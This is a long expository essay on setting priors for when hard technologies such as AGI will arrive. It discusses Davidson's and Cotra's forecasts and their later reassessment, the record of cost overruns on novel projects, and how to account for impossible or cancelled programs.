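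Davidson then assumes that each 1% improvement in the technology has the same unknown chance of producing AGI. This second assumption puts the uncertainty on a logarithmic scale. Someone could accept the economics but reject percentage trials if they thought that each equal absolute improvement had the same chance, an alternative Davidson acknowledges.

Davidson sets the first-trial probability by working out what growth in research the calendar-year forecast implicitly assumed. He takes the typical rate to be 4.3% a year, the average growth in the effective number of US researchers from 1930 to 2014. Counts of published papers suggest that AI research grew faster, at about 11% a year. At that rate, the 64 years to 2020 contained about 159 typical years of research growth, and the 16 years to 2036 would add about 40. With a first-trial probability of 1/300 and one virtual success, the chance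 of AGI by the end of 2036 is 40/(299 + 159 + 40), or 8%. AI's growth rate is about two and a half times the typical one, but this forecast is only double the calendar-year forecast, because faster growth also means more failed trials in the past.

The third measure is the compute used in the largest training run so far, again in 1% steps. Davidson averages four versions of this forecast, one of which is log-uniform. Its lower bound is 10²¹ operations, roughly what it would take to run a brain-sized system for two weeks while fixing its bugs. Its upper bound is 10⁴¹, an estimate of all the computation in animals' nervous systems over evolution. Davidson puts 80% of the probability between these bounds, or 4% per order of magnitude, and 20% above them. By 2020, the language model GPT-3 had been trained with 2.7 orders of magnitude more compute than the lower bound and was not AGI. Ruling out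 that range raises the probability for each remaining order of magnitude to about 4.5%.

Davidson expected the price of compute to fall a hundredfold by 2036. If the largest training run then cost $100 million, it would use 3.3 orders of magnitude more compute than GPT-3's, and the chance of AGI would be 15%. If it cost $100 billion, the chance would be 29%. The other three versions use decaying priors and give between 11% and 18% when Davidson weights the two budgets equally. The average of all four versions is 15%.

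| What counts as effort | Low | Central | High | High, counting only from about 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar years | 1% | 4% | 9% | 12% |
| Researcher-years | 2% | 8% | 15% | 25% |
| Compute | 2% | 15% | 22% | 28% |

All the figures are chances of AGI by the end of 2036. The last column reflects the view that failures before about 2000 are weak evidence, because nobody could then afford computing power comparable to a brain's. Discarding those failures raises the estimate most for forecasters who started out optimistic, because counting them would have lowered those forecasters' estimates the most.

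Davidson combines the three measures by giving each a 30% weight and reserving 10% for the possibility that AGI is impossible. He then lowers the weight on the views on which AGI by 2020 was most likely, just as repeated failure lowers the weight on high hazards. This has little effect in the central mixture, and the result is 7.5%, which he rounds to 8%.

The low estimate of 1% assumes a first-trial probability of 1/1,000, puts no weight on compute, and includes a 20% chance that AGI is impossible. The high estimate of 18% assumes a first-trial probability of 1/100, puts 80% of the weight on researcher-years and compute, and mostly counts trials from a later start date. Davidson set all the weights by intuition.

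The central estimate reaches only 20% by 2100. That is about 0.5% a year up to 2036 and 0.2% a year afterwards. The rate falls partly because Davidson assumes that after 2036 the number of researchers grows more slowly and spending on the largest training run stops growing. Someone who used the same priors but expected the inputs to keep growing at the earlier rate would get a higher figure for 2100.

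### Bio Anchors

The best-tested forecast of this kind is Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, usually called Bio Anchors. Cotra asked how much compute it would take to train a transformative AI system with 2020 algorithms, and when someone would be able and willing to pay for it.

Nobody knew the amount, so Cotra took six guesses from biology. One is the computation a human brain performs between birth and adulthood, and another is what evolution performed in producing humans. Three more start from the size of the brain and use results from machine learning to estimate how much training a system of that size would need. These three differ in how long they assume the system must act before it gets useful feedback, from moments to years. The sixth starts from the amount of information in the human genome. Cotra weighted the guesses and combined them into one distribution, which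 gives appreciable probability to everything from 10²⁴ to 10⁵⁰ operations.

To get dates, Cotra forecast the price of compute, the progress of algorithms and the largest sum anyone would spend on a training run. The result was a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031 and a median of about 2052.

An early response, *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines*, praised the report but argued that it should barely narrow anyone's uncertainty about dates. Cotra had used a very wide distribution for the required compute but single best guesses for the three growth forecasts, so the final range of dates left out uncertainty about growth. The comment also objected to Cotra's assumption that the price of compute would halve every 2.5 years for 50 years, since it had recently been halving about every 3.5. Correcting both problems would make the forecast wider and later. The commenter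 expected AI in very roughly 10 to 100 years both before and after reading the report.

One reader replied that more uncertainty about growth makes early dates more likely as well as late ones, so the criticism was also a reason to raise the probability of AI by 2030. Another argued for a slowdown, because growth in computing power might depend on spending an ever larger share of the economy on chips, which cannot continue indefinitely. The cost of a leading chip factory doubles about every four years, while the world economy takes about 25 years to double. If both trends continued, a single factory would cost as much as the world's annual output by about 2080.

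### What growth turned out to be

According to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, effective compute grew about 10.7-fold a year in the early 2020s, while Cotra's forecast and Davidson's later one had assumed about 3.6-fold. Training compute alone grew 3.6-fold a year, and each year better algorithms tripled what a given amount of compute could achieve, where the forecasters had expected a gain of 30%. On a logarithmic scale, underestimating algorithmic progress accounts for about three quarters of the gap between the two growth rates for effective compute.

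Cotra based her estimate of algorithmic progress mainly on one paper about image recognition. Between 2012 and 2019, the compute needed to match a well-known 2012 system fell 44-fold, halving about every 16 months. Cotra assumed slower progress for transformative AI because researchers can optimize directly for a narrow benchmark, whereas nobody had yet trained a transformative system. Later research found that measured progress can differ by a factor of ten between easy tasks, where researchers have already made the obvious improvements, and hard ones. Matching a 2012 image classifier was an easy task. Cotra had written that she spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any of the model's other three main components.

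The early dispute over chip prices mattered much less than the error about algorithms. Whether prices halve every 2.5 or 3.5 years makes a difference of 1.7 orders of magnitude over 50 years, while the error about algorithms grew that large in under five years. The reader who had pointed to the early dates was right that uncertainty about growth could move the forecast for AI earlier, and the commenter was right that the report had left that uncertainty out. Marius Hobbhahn, who later founded the AI safety organization Apollo Research, had made the same criticism of the single best guesses and had also expected algorithms to improve faster than Cotra expected.

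The retrospective describes the gap between the systems of 2020 and AGI, on Cotra's assumptions, as about twelve orders of magnitude. If effective compute grew 3.6-fold a year, it would close that gap in roughly 22 years, by about 2042. If it grew 10.7-fold a year, it would take roughly 12 years, until about 2032. Cotra's own median was later than 2042 because she did not expect growth to stay constant.

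In 2025, John Crox put the measured growth rates into Davidson's later model, which allows for AI speeding up AI research, and got a date for AGI of about 2030. A RAND review by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, gives the date before this recalculation as 2040. Correcting the growth rates alone moved the date to late 2034. The rest of the shift came from cutting the compute required for full automation from 10³⁶ operations to about 2 × 10³², based on the judgment that the AI systems of late 2024 could already do about 2.5% of AI research tasks.

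The same data would raise Davidson's 2021 log-uniform forecast, which counts compute but not algorithmic gains. If training compute grew 3.6-fold a year from 2020 to 2036, it would cover 8.9 orders of magnitude instead of the 3.3 to 6.3 that Davidson considered. At 4.5% per order of magnitude, the chance of AGI by 2036 would be about 40%.

Faster algorithmic progress, however, makes AGI by 2036 look less likely in one of Davidson's other versions, which uses the same image-recognition paper to compare researchers with compute. While the field's total researcher-years roughly doubled, better algorithms had the same effect as five or six doublings of compute. Davidson therefore treated one doubling of researcher-years as equivalent to about five doublings of compute, and got a 10% chance of AGI by 2036. Had algorithms improved threefold a year over the same period, the ratio would have been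 about eleven and the chance about 6%. The chance falls because extra compute looks less important when researchers achieve more. In Bio Anchors, the same evidence brings the forecast forward because the requirement is a fixed amount of compute.

### What the prior over effort has been tested on

A forecast like Cotra's estimates when AGI will arrive by dividing the effort it requires by the rate at which that effort is made. The assumed rate has turned out to be wrong, but nobody will know how much effort AGI requires until somebody builds it.

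The failure to build AGI so far is weak evidence about how much probability to assign to each order of magnitude of effort. If effective compute has grown 10.7-fold a year since 2020, it has risen by about six orders of magnitude. A forecaster who assigned 5% to each would have given about a 70% chance of no AGI by now. The failure raises the chance for the next order of magnitude from 5% to about 7%, and it is little evidence against a starting value of 2% or 8%.

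The capabilities of AI systems are better evidence. Cotra's estimates depended partly on whether AGI would have to plan over seconds, weeks or years. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* reports that AI could already do most tasks that take a person seconds and was approaching tasks that take a day, so planning over seconds is no longer a plausible threshold for AGI. It also argues that AGI probably doesn't need to plan over years, because people can split most long projects into shorter ones. If so, the answer lies between the extreme guesses. Removing those guesses barely changes the forecast, because they roughly cancel out. The retrospective leaves open whether this was due to good design or luck.

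Apart from his dispute with Humbali about humility, Eliezer Yudkowsky objected that the biological quantities in Bio Anchors had no reliable connection to what engineers would need to build AGI. He expected a new approach to AI to make the calculation irrelevant, a change that no steady rate of algorithmic progress could represent. He also argued that AGI would come before the 2050s, because if existing methods were going to take that long, researchers would find better ones first.

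The retrospective concludes that no such new approach had appeared by early 2026, and that progress had mostly followed measurable trends. The closest thing to an exception came around 2024, when developers began letting models use more computation while answering, which measures of training compute leave out. Yudkowsky's expectation about timing looks more accurate than Cotra's median. But this doesn't show that his objection to the method was right, because the error about algorithms would have made the forecast too late even if the biological guesses had been perfect.

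*Open Thread 422*, posted on the same blog after the retrospective, describes a more specific problem with the requirement, which a reader, David Schneider-Joseph, pointed out. Cotra had estimated that the algorithms of 2020 were about 2.5 orders of magnitude less efficient than the brain, give or take one. She based this on comparing human inventions with their natural counterparts, such as dialysis machines with kidneys, or solar panels with leaves. Most of these comparisons have nothing to do with the state of AI in 2020, so someone making them 20 years earlier or later would have reached much the same figure.

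This is a serious problem when algorithms improve quickly. Twenty years of progress at 30% a year comes to 2.3 orders of magnitude, about the size of the estimated gap. At threefold a year, it comes to 9.5. Without a reason to tie the estimate to a particular year, a forecaster cannot tell how much of the gap researchers have already closed. The blogger asked whether everyone who had studied the report had missed this. Correcting the growth rate does not fix the problem, and it makes the choice of year matter more.

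Fast growth also makes a forecast less sensitive to the prior over effort, for as long as the growth lasts. Sarma and colleagues warn that modest changes to the biological estimates can move a forecast by decades, which is true when growth is slow. If cheaper chips were the only source of progress and prices halved every 2.5 years, an error of one order of magnitude in the requirement would move the date by about eight years. With growth of 10.7-fold a year, the same error moves it by about one year.

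### How newer models set the requirement

Later forecasters have tried to estimate the requirement from AI systems instead of from biology. In a 2023 report for Open Philanthropy, Davidson estimated that an AI able to perform all cognitive tasks would need about 10,000 times as much effective compute as one able to perform 20% of them. That increase would take about seven years if effective compute grew 3.6-fold a year, and about four years if it grew 10.7-fold, without counting any speed-up from the AI itself. The forecaster still has to judge when AI can perform 20% of the tasks, but that is easier to observe than the computation performed by evolution.

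In 2023, Epoch AI built a model based on scaling laws, which relate a language model's prediction errors to its size and the amount of its training data. The researchers used these laws to estimate how much training a model would need to write text as long as a scientific paper that is hard to tell from an expert's. They reasoned that an AI able to do this could probably do the science too. Because another method might need less computation, they treated the result as a soft upper limit and shifted the distribution downwards. For example, a requirement of 10³² operations became 10³⁰. They also updated on the fact that training runs of about 10²⁵ operations had not produced transformative AI, much as one would with the threshold model.

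Unlike Cotra, they also used distributions for the growth rates, and they set limits on how far algorithms could improve and how much of the world's output could go into one training run. The median date for transformative AI was 2029, with a 10% chance by 2025 and a 10% chance after 2084. The model gave a 57% chance by 2030, 85% by 2050 and 91% by 2100. More than half of the probability fell in the first seven years, and only six percentage points fell in the last 50, after most of the growth had reached its limits. The researchers presented these figures as the output of a simple extrapolation, not as their overall view.

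The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that includes Daniel Kokotajlo, first predicts an earlier milestone called the automated coder. An AI company reaches this milestone when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. In the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median forecast for the automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, three months after the group published its model.

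The group originally set the requirement by extrapolating the length of the coding tasks that AI could complete. During 2026 it added two other measures, AI companies' revenue and how much AI speeds up programmers. In a simplified version of the last method, AI makes programmers twice as fast today, the gain above normal speed doubles every five months, and the automated coder corresponds to a twentyfold speed-up. The gain then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 21 months. Raising the target to a 32-fold speed-up adds only about three and a half months. The forecast depends on the trend continuing and on the chosen speed-up being enough, and almost not at all on a wide prior over effort. One study of programmers found far smaller gains than AI companies' own staff reported.

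Slower growth still stretches the late end of these forecasts. In a reply to a reader, a member of the AI Futures Project said that another year of data should normally reduce uncertainty about dates, but could increase it if progress proved disappointing. The remaining probability would then fall in later years, and it would be spread over more of them because the group expects compute and the research workforce to be growing more slowly by then. Later in 2026, using one forecaster's inputs, the group's model gave a 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035, if only technical limits slowed development. That forecaster thought the model was overconfident and lowered the figures to 60% and 80%.

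Other forecasts give widely different dates. Sarma and colleagues report that the median forecast for AGI on Metaculus was about 2033 in early 2026, using a definition that is easier to meet than many others. In a large 2023 survey, AI researchers gave a median of 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. This 69-year gap within one survey is far larger than the difference between the growth rates in Bio Anchors could explain.

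## Cost overruns on first-of-a-kind projects

Records of past projects are one check on how wide a prior over effort should be. The running example covers five orders of magnitude, and Davidson's log-uniform prior over computation covers 20. Most cost estimates have missed by far less. A project that costs twice its estimate has an overrun of 100%, which is 0.3 orders of magnitude. A project that overruns by a whole order of magnitude costs ten times its estimate, an overrun of 900%.

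### How far costs have exceeded estimates

One of the largest datasets on cost overruns covers business software, most of which uses proven technology. *The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues, 2022) compared the final costs of 4,677 IT projects with the estimates in their business cases. The median project cost what its planners expected, but a few extreme cases raised the average to 1.8 times the estimate, or 0.26 orders of magnitude above it. The worst was a customization job budgeted at $1,500 that cost $425,000, about 2.4 orders of magnitude more.

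Among projects that cost more than twice their estimate, the overruns fit a power law with an α of 1.3. (The paper reports the exponent of the density curve, 2.3, which is always one higher than α.) A project in this tail has about a 12% chance of costing more than ten times its estimate. The paper gives two different sizes for the tail, 495 projects (11% of the sample) and 26.5% of the observations, so the fitted curve implies that between 1% and 3% of all projects cost more than ten times their estimate. The data contain more such projects than the curve predicts.

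A Pareto prior over difficulty has the same shape as the IT curve, but AGI forecasters have used much longer tails. With an α of 1.3, the next tenfold increase in effort has a 95% chance of being enough, compared with 68% when α is 0.5, the lower end of Davidson's range. The IT curve also describes multiples of an estimate, so it can't be applied to a problem whose cost nobody has been able to estimate.

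Flyvbjerg and colleagues think the long tail arises because the parts of an IT system depend on one another, so problems in one part spread to others. They simulated 5,000 projects with 300 components each and again found a power-law tail. But they made two components unusually well connected and let the first faulty component cost up to about 280 times its budget, so the simulation shows only that this explanation is possible.

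Energy projects have smaller average overruns. According to Power Magazine, Benjamin Sovacool and Hanee Ryu of Boston University studied 662 of them in 83 countries, dating from 1936 to 2024. More than three fifths went over budget, and the average overrun was 40.6%, or 0.15 orders of magnitude. Together the projects cost $1.358 trillion, about two thirds more than the $812 billion budgeted. This total overrun is larger than the 40.6% average, which suggests that the larger projects had proportionally larger overruns.

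NASA's current projects have stayed closer still to their estimates. GAO's *NASA* (2026), an annual review by the US Government Accountability Office, lists the original and latest cost estimates for 18 major projects in development. The latest estimates total 11% more than the original ones. The largest increase, for the experimental Low Boom Flight Demonstrator aircraft, is 55%, or 0.19 orders of magnitude. These figures leave out some of the eventual overruns, because most of the projects are unfinished and NASA has cancelled, paused or stopped work on several.

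The largest average errors come from US weapons programs of the 1940s and 1950s. *Predictability of the Costs, Time, and Success of Development* (Marshall and Meckling, 1962) compared the earliest and latest estimates of unit production cost for 22 aircraft and missiles. On average the latest estimate was 6.5 times the earliest, and for one missile it was 57.6 times. Much of this increase occurred because the military bought fewer weapons than planned, which raised the cost of each one. Two analysts separately corrected for this and for inflation. One got an average ratio of 3.2 and a maximum of 14.7, and the other got 2.4 and 7.1. The corrected averages are equivalent to 0.4 to 0.5 orders of magnitude.

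### The pioneer-plant study

A RAND study for the US Department of Energy is more relevant to unbuilt technologies because it deals mainly with new industrial processes and includes estimates from the research stage. In *Understanding Cost Growth and Performance Shortfalls in Pioneer Process Plants*, Merrow, Phillips and Myers (1981) collected 106 cost estimates for 40 chemical, oil and minerals plants in North America. They corrected for inflation and for changes in what the owners wanted to build, and removed the cost of new regulations, strikes, bad weather and other events the estimators could not have foreseen. Such outside causes explained only about a quarter of the average shortfall in the estimates.

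| When the firm made the estimate | Number of estimates | Average estimate, as a share of actual cost | Actual cost as a multiple of the estimate, one standard deviation either side | Width of that range, in orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| During research | 7 | 49% | 1.4 to 3.7 | 0.43 |
| Before fully defining the project | 18 | 62% | 1.2 to 2.5 | 0.33 |
| After defining the project | 30 | 78% | 1.1 to 1.6 | 0.16 |
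| During engineering design | 27 | 83% | 1.05 to 1.4 | 0.13 |
| With the design nearly complete | 24 | 93% | 0.99 to 1.2 | 0.07 |

The plants cost about twice as much as the earliest estimates, which estimators conventionally expected to be within about 40% of the actual cost in either direction. The estimates became more accurate, and their errors varied less, as the engineers learned more about the plant and its site. The worst estimate at any stage was less than a fifth of the actual cost, an error of at least 0.7 orders of magnitude.

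### Does novelty widen the errors?

Merrow and colleagues found that cost estimates were less accurate for plants with more unproven technology. Other things being equal, the estimate as a share of the actual cost fell by about three percentage points for each additional 10% of the estimated investment in commercially untried steps. Vague plans reduced accuracy more when the process was still in research.

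Their equation predicts that an otherwise average plant will cost 1.2 times its estimate if the process is proven and none of the steps are new, and 1.9 times if the process is still in research and half of the investment is in untried steps. Both figures assume that the firm made the estimate when it knew little about the site and had done little engineering. The equation accounts for 83% of the variation in the accuracy of the estimates, using facts that are mostly available early in a project. The researchers fitted it to the same 106 estimates, so it would probably do worse on new plants.

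This shows that novelty makes estimates too low, but a forecaster choosing the width of a prior also needs to know whether novelty makes the errors more varied. If every novel plant cost exactly twice its estimate, doubling the estimates would remove the error. In the weapons data, novelty has both effects. Marshall and Meckling asked technical experts to classify the 22 programs by the size of the advance each sought. Each pair of figures in the table below comes from the two analysts' corrections.

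| Technical advance | Programs | Average cost increase | Range of increases | Standard deviation, in orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 6 | 1.3 and 1.4 times | 0.8 to 2.0 times | 0.10 and 0.16 |
| Medium | 6 | 1.8 and 1.7 times | 0.6 to 2.8 times | 0.17 and 0.26 |
| Large | 10 | 5.0 and 3.4 times | 0.8 to 14.7 times | 0.45 and 0.39 |

The spread for large advances is more than twice the spread for small ones, whichever analyst's figures are used. The true difference may be greater, because three of the ten most ambitious programs had no estimates from early in development, and their costs barely rose after the first available estimate. But the groups are small, and experts who knew which programs had gone badly may have been more likely to call those programs ambitious.

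In an earlier RAND report, *A Review of Cost Estimation in New Technologies*, Merrow, Chapel and Worthing (1979) also named novelty as a main source of error, along with poorly defined systems and changes of plan. But familiar technologies can have large overruns too. Companies have been building nuclear plants since the 1950s, yet nuclear power carried the highest investment risk in the study of energy projects and solar the lowest, according to pv magazine's *Nuclear power carries highest investment risk, solar shows lowest, say US researchers* (2025).

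### Three estimates for the Orion capsule

The size of an overrun depends on which baseline it is measured against. NASA's original baseline for its Orion spacecraft was a total cost of $11.3 billion and a crewed launch in April 2023. In August 2021 NASA approved a new baseline of $13.8 billion and a launch in May 2024. Orion carried astronauts around the Moon in April 2026, three years later than first planned. The latest cost estimate is $14.8 billion, which is $3.5 billion over the original baseline and $1 billion over the new one.

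The overrun is 31%, or 0.12 orders of magnitude, measured from the original baseline, but only 7% measured from the 2021 baseline. The same auditors had warned about this effect in an early review. According to the National Space Society's *Government Accountability Office released NASA Assessments of Selected Large-Scale Projects*, they found average cost growth of 13% in ten projects since their latest baselines, which were only two or three years old. Some had already grown much more before those baselines were set.

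Even the original baseline came late, because NASA sets one only after a project has completed its preliminary design and should have finished developing its technology. About $4.5 billion of Orion's original $11.3 billion was for this earlier phase and for operating the capsule. The remaining $6.8 billion was for development, and that cost grew by $3.5 billion, or 51%. Orion also had a precedent in the Apollo capsules, which had taken astronauts to the Moon half a century earlier, so NASA knew from the start that such a craft could work and roughly what it had to do.

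### Comparing the errors with the priors

Standard deviations allow a direct comparison between past errors and log-uniform priors.

| Distribution | Standard deviation, in orders of magnitude |
|---|---|
| Errors in research-stage estimates for pioneer plants | about 0.2 |
| Errors for weapons that sought large advances | about 0.4 |
| Log-uniform prior over 3.3 orders of magnitude, the narrowest that passes Cotton-Barratt's test | 1.0 |
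| Log-uniform prior over five orders, as in the running example | 1.4 |
| Log-uniform prior over 20 orders | 5.8 |

By one analyst's figures, nine of the ten most ambitious weapons cost between one and ten times their first estimate. Under Cotton-Barratt's test, a prior can put at most 30% probability on a range that wide. The prior in the running example is more than three times as wide as the range of errors in these weapons' cost estimates, and a prior over 20 orders of magnitude is about 14 times as wide.

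These overruns don't show that the priors are too wide, because the people who made the estimates knew much more than someone facing a problem of unknown difficulty. Marshall and Meckling deliberately excluded the most uncertain kind of work, so they studied the development of jet aircraft, for example, but not the invention of the jet engine. The people estimating costs for the pioneer plants at least had a process to work from, even at the research stage. The recorded costs also usually leave out the research that produced the process, which a prior over difficulty is meant to cover.

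The way projects enter the datasets narrows the spread further. A firm that gets a high early estimate may keep the project in research until it finds a cheaper design, so it mostly builds plants that looked affordable. Flyvbjerg and colleagues left out IT projects that their owners had terminated, and these had probably gone worse than the rest. The pioneer-plant study likewise covers only plants that firms finished.

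A finished plant may still not work properly. Merrow and colleagues had production records for 43 plants, and 22 were still producing less than 85% of their intended output in the second six months after start-up. Nearly a quarter produced no more than half. The construction cost of a plant that doesn't work properly is a lower limit on the effort needed to get it working.

Other features of the data make estimators look more ignorant than they were. Firms are more likely to approve a project if its estimate is mistakenly low, which raises the average overrun among approved projects. Weapons contractors also had strong reasons to underestimate costs and faced little penalty for doing so. Some of the error therefore came from these incentives, and a forecaster with no stake in the decision should be able to avoid that part.

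### Setting a prior with and without a design

When a design exists, a forecaster can correct its cost estimate using the record of similar projects. In this method, called reference-class forecasting, the forecaster chooses comparable past projects, finds the ratios of their actual costs to estimates made at the same stage, and multiplies the new estimate by the full range of those ratios. Marshall and Meckling made a similar proposal in 1962, that every cost estimate come with figures for its likely bias and error. RAND later turned the pioneer-plant equations into a practical tool, and the *Pioneer Plants Study User's Manual* (Horvath 1983) provides instructions and worked examples.

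Suppose engineers at the research stage estimate that a new kind of plant will cost $1 billion. The pioneer-plant record suggests a cost of about $2 billion, with a one-standard-deviation range of $1.4 billion to $3.7 billion. If the errors roughly follow a bell curve, that range holds about two thirds of the probability. The log-uniform prior in the running example would put less than 9% there, so using it here would discard most of what the engineers had learned.

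The record is old, but estimators don't seem to have improved much with experience. Merrow and colleagues found no improvement among plants spanning about 12 years, and Flyvbjerg and colleagues found no significant change over 13 years of IT projects. A bigger danger than the record's age is correcting the same estimate twice. By 1981 some firms had begun adding allowances based on the RAND results, so anyone applying the correction has to check what the estimate already includes.

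Many unbuilt technologies combine a part that engineers can design with a problem that nobody yet knows how to solve. The earlier variant of the running example, which adds a $5 billion plant to the research, has both. If the $5 billion is a research-stage estimate, the plant would probably cost about $10 billion, judging by the pioneer-plant record. The lowest possible total then rises from $5.1 billion to roughly $10 billion, but the median rises only from $37 billion to $42 billion, because the research accounts for most of it. Uncertainty about the scale of the research therefore matters much more than even a 100% overrun on the plant.

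When a technology has no design yet, past cost overruns set only a lower limit on the width of the prior. The forecaster knows less than the people who estimated the costs of the most ambitious weapons, so the prior's standard deviation should be more than about 0.4 orders of magnitude. For a log-uniform prior, that means a range of more than about one and a half orders. For the pioneer plants, the spread of errors was about six times as wide at the research stage as when the design was nearly complete. The spread was presumably wider still before there was a process whose cost could be estimated, but there are no estimates from that stage, so the record can't settle whether the prior should span three, five or 20 orders of magnitude.

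## Abandoned programs and technologies that may be impossible

Records of cost overruns mostly cover finished projects. Many research programs never produce a working technology, sometimes because funding stopped and sometimes because the goal was impossible on any budget. Forecasters need a way to include both kinds of program.

### A reserve for impossibility

An impossible technology has no difficulty D, so a prior over D leaves it out. The forecaster can instead set aside a probability q that no amount of effort will succeed, and spread the other 1 − q over the possible difficulties as before. Let S be the chance, judged at the outset, that a solvable problem would still be unsolved after the effort spent so far. An impossible problem is certain to be unsolved, so after that much failure

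chance that the technology is impossible = q / (q + (1 − q) · S)

If the forecaster in the running example, with a log-uniform prior from $100 million to $10 trillion, sets q at 20%, the odds that the technology is possible start at 4 to 1. A possible technology has a 60% chance of remaining unsolved after $10 billion of spending, so spending that much without success lowers the odds to 2.4 to 1.

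| Total spent without success | S | Chance that the technology is impossible | Chance that the next tenfold increase succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | 100% | 20% | 16% |
| $1 billion | 80% | 24% | 19% |
| $10 billion | 60% | 29% | 24% |
| $100 billion | 40% | 38% | 31% |
| $1 trillion | 20% | 56% | 44% |

As in the search for the lost document, the next step becomes more promising even as the whole search becomes more likely to fail.

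Late in a program, the update depends heavily on the upper bound. The forecaster above would be certain that the technology was impossible once spending reached the $10 trillion bound. If the 80% instead followed the Pareto prior from the running example, which gives every tenfold increase in spending a 20% chance of success, the chance of impossibility after $1 trillion would be 38% rather than 56%.

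Davidson assigned a 10% to 20% probability to AGI being impossible, and tested how assigning 20% would change forecasts that measure effort in calendar years.

| First-trial probability | Chance by 2020 that AGI is impossible | Chance of AGI by 2036, no reserve | Chance of AGI by 2036, 20% reserve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/1,000 | 21% | 1.5% | 1.2% |
| 1/300 | 23% | 4.2% | 3.2% |
| 1/100 | 29% | 8.9% | 6.3% |
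| 1/50 | 37% | 12% | 7.9% |
| 1/20 | 52% | 16% | 7.7% |
| 1/10 | 67% | 18% | 5.9% |

With some probability reserved for AGI being impossible, a forecaster who starts out very optimistic ends up with a lower forecast than one who starts out moderately optimistic. Someone who gave the first year a 10% chance of success would find 64 years of failure very surprising if AGI were possible, so they would shift heavily toward impossibility. Davidson considers such large updates implausible and takes them as a strong reason to keep the first-trial probability below 1/20. Another reading is that the most optimistic priors give too little probability to AGI being possible but hard, so impossibility gains probability that should go to that case.

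### Impossible or very hard?

A prior with a long tail can make the same predictions, up to some level of spending, as one that reserves probability for impossibility. The Pareto prior in the running example puts 33% of its probability on costs above $10 trillion. A second forecaster could copy that curve up to $10 trillion and assign the remaining 33% to "impossible". The two forecasters would agree about the chance of success at every level of spending up to $10 trillion, even after updating on failures, so no run of failures short of that sum could show which of them was right. For example, after $10 billion had been spent without success, both would give a 51% chance that $10 trillion will not be enough.

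Davidson uses the reserve in this looser way. He raised the weight on AGI being impossible to allow for the view that AGI has too many independent parts to be built within a century.

The distinction between impossible and expensive hardly matters to a funder with a limited budget until another kind of evidence arrives. Suppose that, after $10 billion of failure, physicists prove that the technology is possible but learn nothing about its cost. The second forecaster drops the probability reserved for impossibility and raises the chance of success within the next tenfold increase in spending from 20% to 41%. The first forecaster had already assumed that the technology was possible, and stays at 20%. Forecasters who expect to learn more about feasibility therefore need to decide how much of their tail probability to assign to the technology being impossible and how much to its being expensive.

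### What a cancelled program shows

If a funder cancels a program after spending $1 billion, the forecaster learns only that the difficulty exceeds $1 billion. Statisticians call such a case censored. A forecaster who leaves censored cases out of a reference class underestimates how difficult technologies are, and one who treats them all as impossible overestimates it.

Suppose 20 programs have tried to build comparable technologies, and funders cancel programs only when spending reaches $1 billion, $10 billion or $100 billion.

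| Range of total spending | Programs entering the range | Successes within it | Cancelled at the end of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to $1 billion | 20 | 4 | 6 |
| $1 billion to $10 billion | 10 | 2 | 4 |
| $10 billion to $100 billion | 4 | 1 | 3 |

Someone who studies only the seven successes will conclude that $10 billion is enough 86% of the time and that $100 billion is always enough. Including the 13 cancelled programs and treating them as impossible lowers the chance of success to 30% by $10 billion and 35% by $100 billion.

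Survival analysis, which medical researchers use when some patients leave a study early, counts each program only for as long as it ran. Of the 20 programs that entered the first range, 80% did not succeed within it. The same was true of 80% of the ten that entered the second range and 75% of the four that entered the third. Multiplying these rates gives a 48% chance that a program would still be unsuccessful after $100 billion. The estimated chance of success is therefore 20% by $1 billion, 36% by $10 billion and 52% by $100 billion.

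The remaining 48% covers technologies that cost more than $100 billion and technologies that are impossible. A cure model, a type of survival analysis, is meant to separate the two by including a fraction of cases in which the event never happens. (In medicine, these are the patients who are cured and never relapse.) To estimate that fraction, the forecaster has to assume how the difficulties of the solvable problems are distributed. In the example, the second and third ranges each added 16 percentage points to the chance of success. If the next three tenfold increases each add 16 points too, they account for the whole 48%, and none of the technologies is impossible. If only the next one does, 32% are impossible. The data from the 20 programs fit both assumptions equally well.

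The method also assumes that funders cancel programs for reasons unrelated to how much work remains. If they mostly cancel the hopeless ones, the true chance of success by $100 billion is closer to 35% than to 52%.

### Rates of cancellation and failure

The US military keeps unusually complete records of its large programs. McNicol (2017), in *Influences on the Timing and Frequency of Cancellations and Truncations*, examined 312 major weapons and equipment programs that entered engineering development between 1965 and 2009. The military or its political overseers cancelled 58 (19%) before any complete units were produced for use outside testing. These cancellations came an average of five and a half years after engineering development began, though one program lasted more than 19 years.

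A 19% rate is probably too low for an unbuilt technology with no known design. The count starts once a program has a design and official approval, so it omits ideas that failed in the laboratory. It also counts a program as a success even if the military bought only a fraction of the planned quantity. Of 162 completed programs, 24 delivered less than half of that quantity.

A list of failures that omits the total number of programs is less useful because it doesn't show how often programs fail. Breaking Defense reported a think tank's count of a dozen major US programs that ended within a decade with nothing in service, at a total cost of $46 billion. The most expensive was the Army's Future Combat Systems, at $18.1 billion.

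In *Why Are Clinical Development Success Rates Falling?*, Chancellor (2024) reports that 6.7% of drug candidates entering Phase I, the first stage of human trials, win approval. The figure comes from 10,954 programs between 2014 and 2023, each testing one drug against one disease. Earlier editions of the analysis gave 10.4%, 9.6% and 7.9%. Some of the decline may reflect companies abandoning weak candidates sooner, since the pass rate fell furthest in Phase I.

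Over a longer period, the failure rate has moved up and down. *Need for NAMs* (Filipova, Boomgaarden and colleagues, 2026) combined 60 published failure rates from 25 studies. The average was about 90% for the 1960s, 80% for the 1980s and 91% for the 2010s.

These rates depend on how researchers handle missing and unfinished cases. In *Estimation of clinical trial success rates and related parameters*, Wong, Siah and Lo (2018) applied two methods to the same industry data for 2000 to 2015. They got an approval rate of 6.9% with the usual method, which multiplies the pass rates observed in each phase, and 13.8% with their own, which follows each program from start to finish. If a drug appears in Phase III with no record of Phase II, they assume it passed Phase II. The usual method leaves such cases out, which lowers the pass rates because all of those drugs had advanced.

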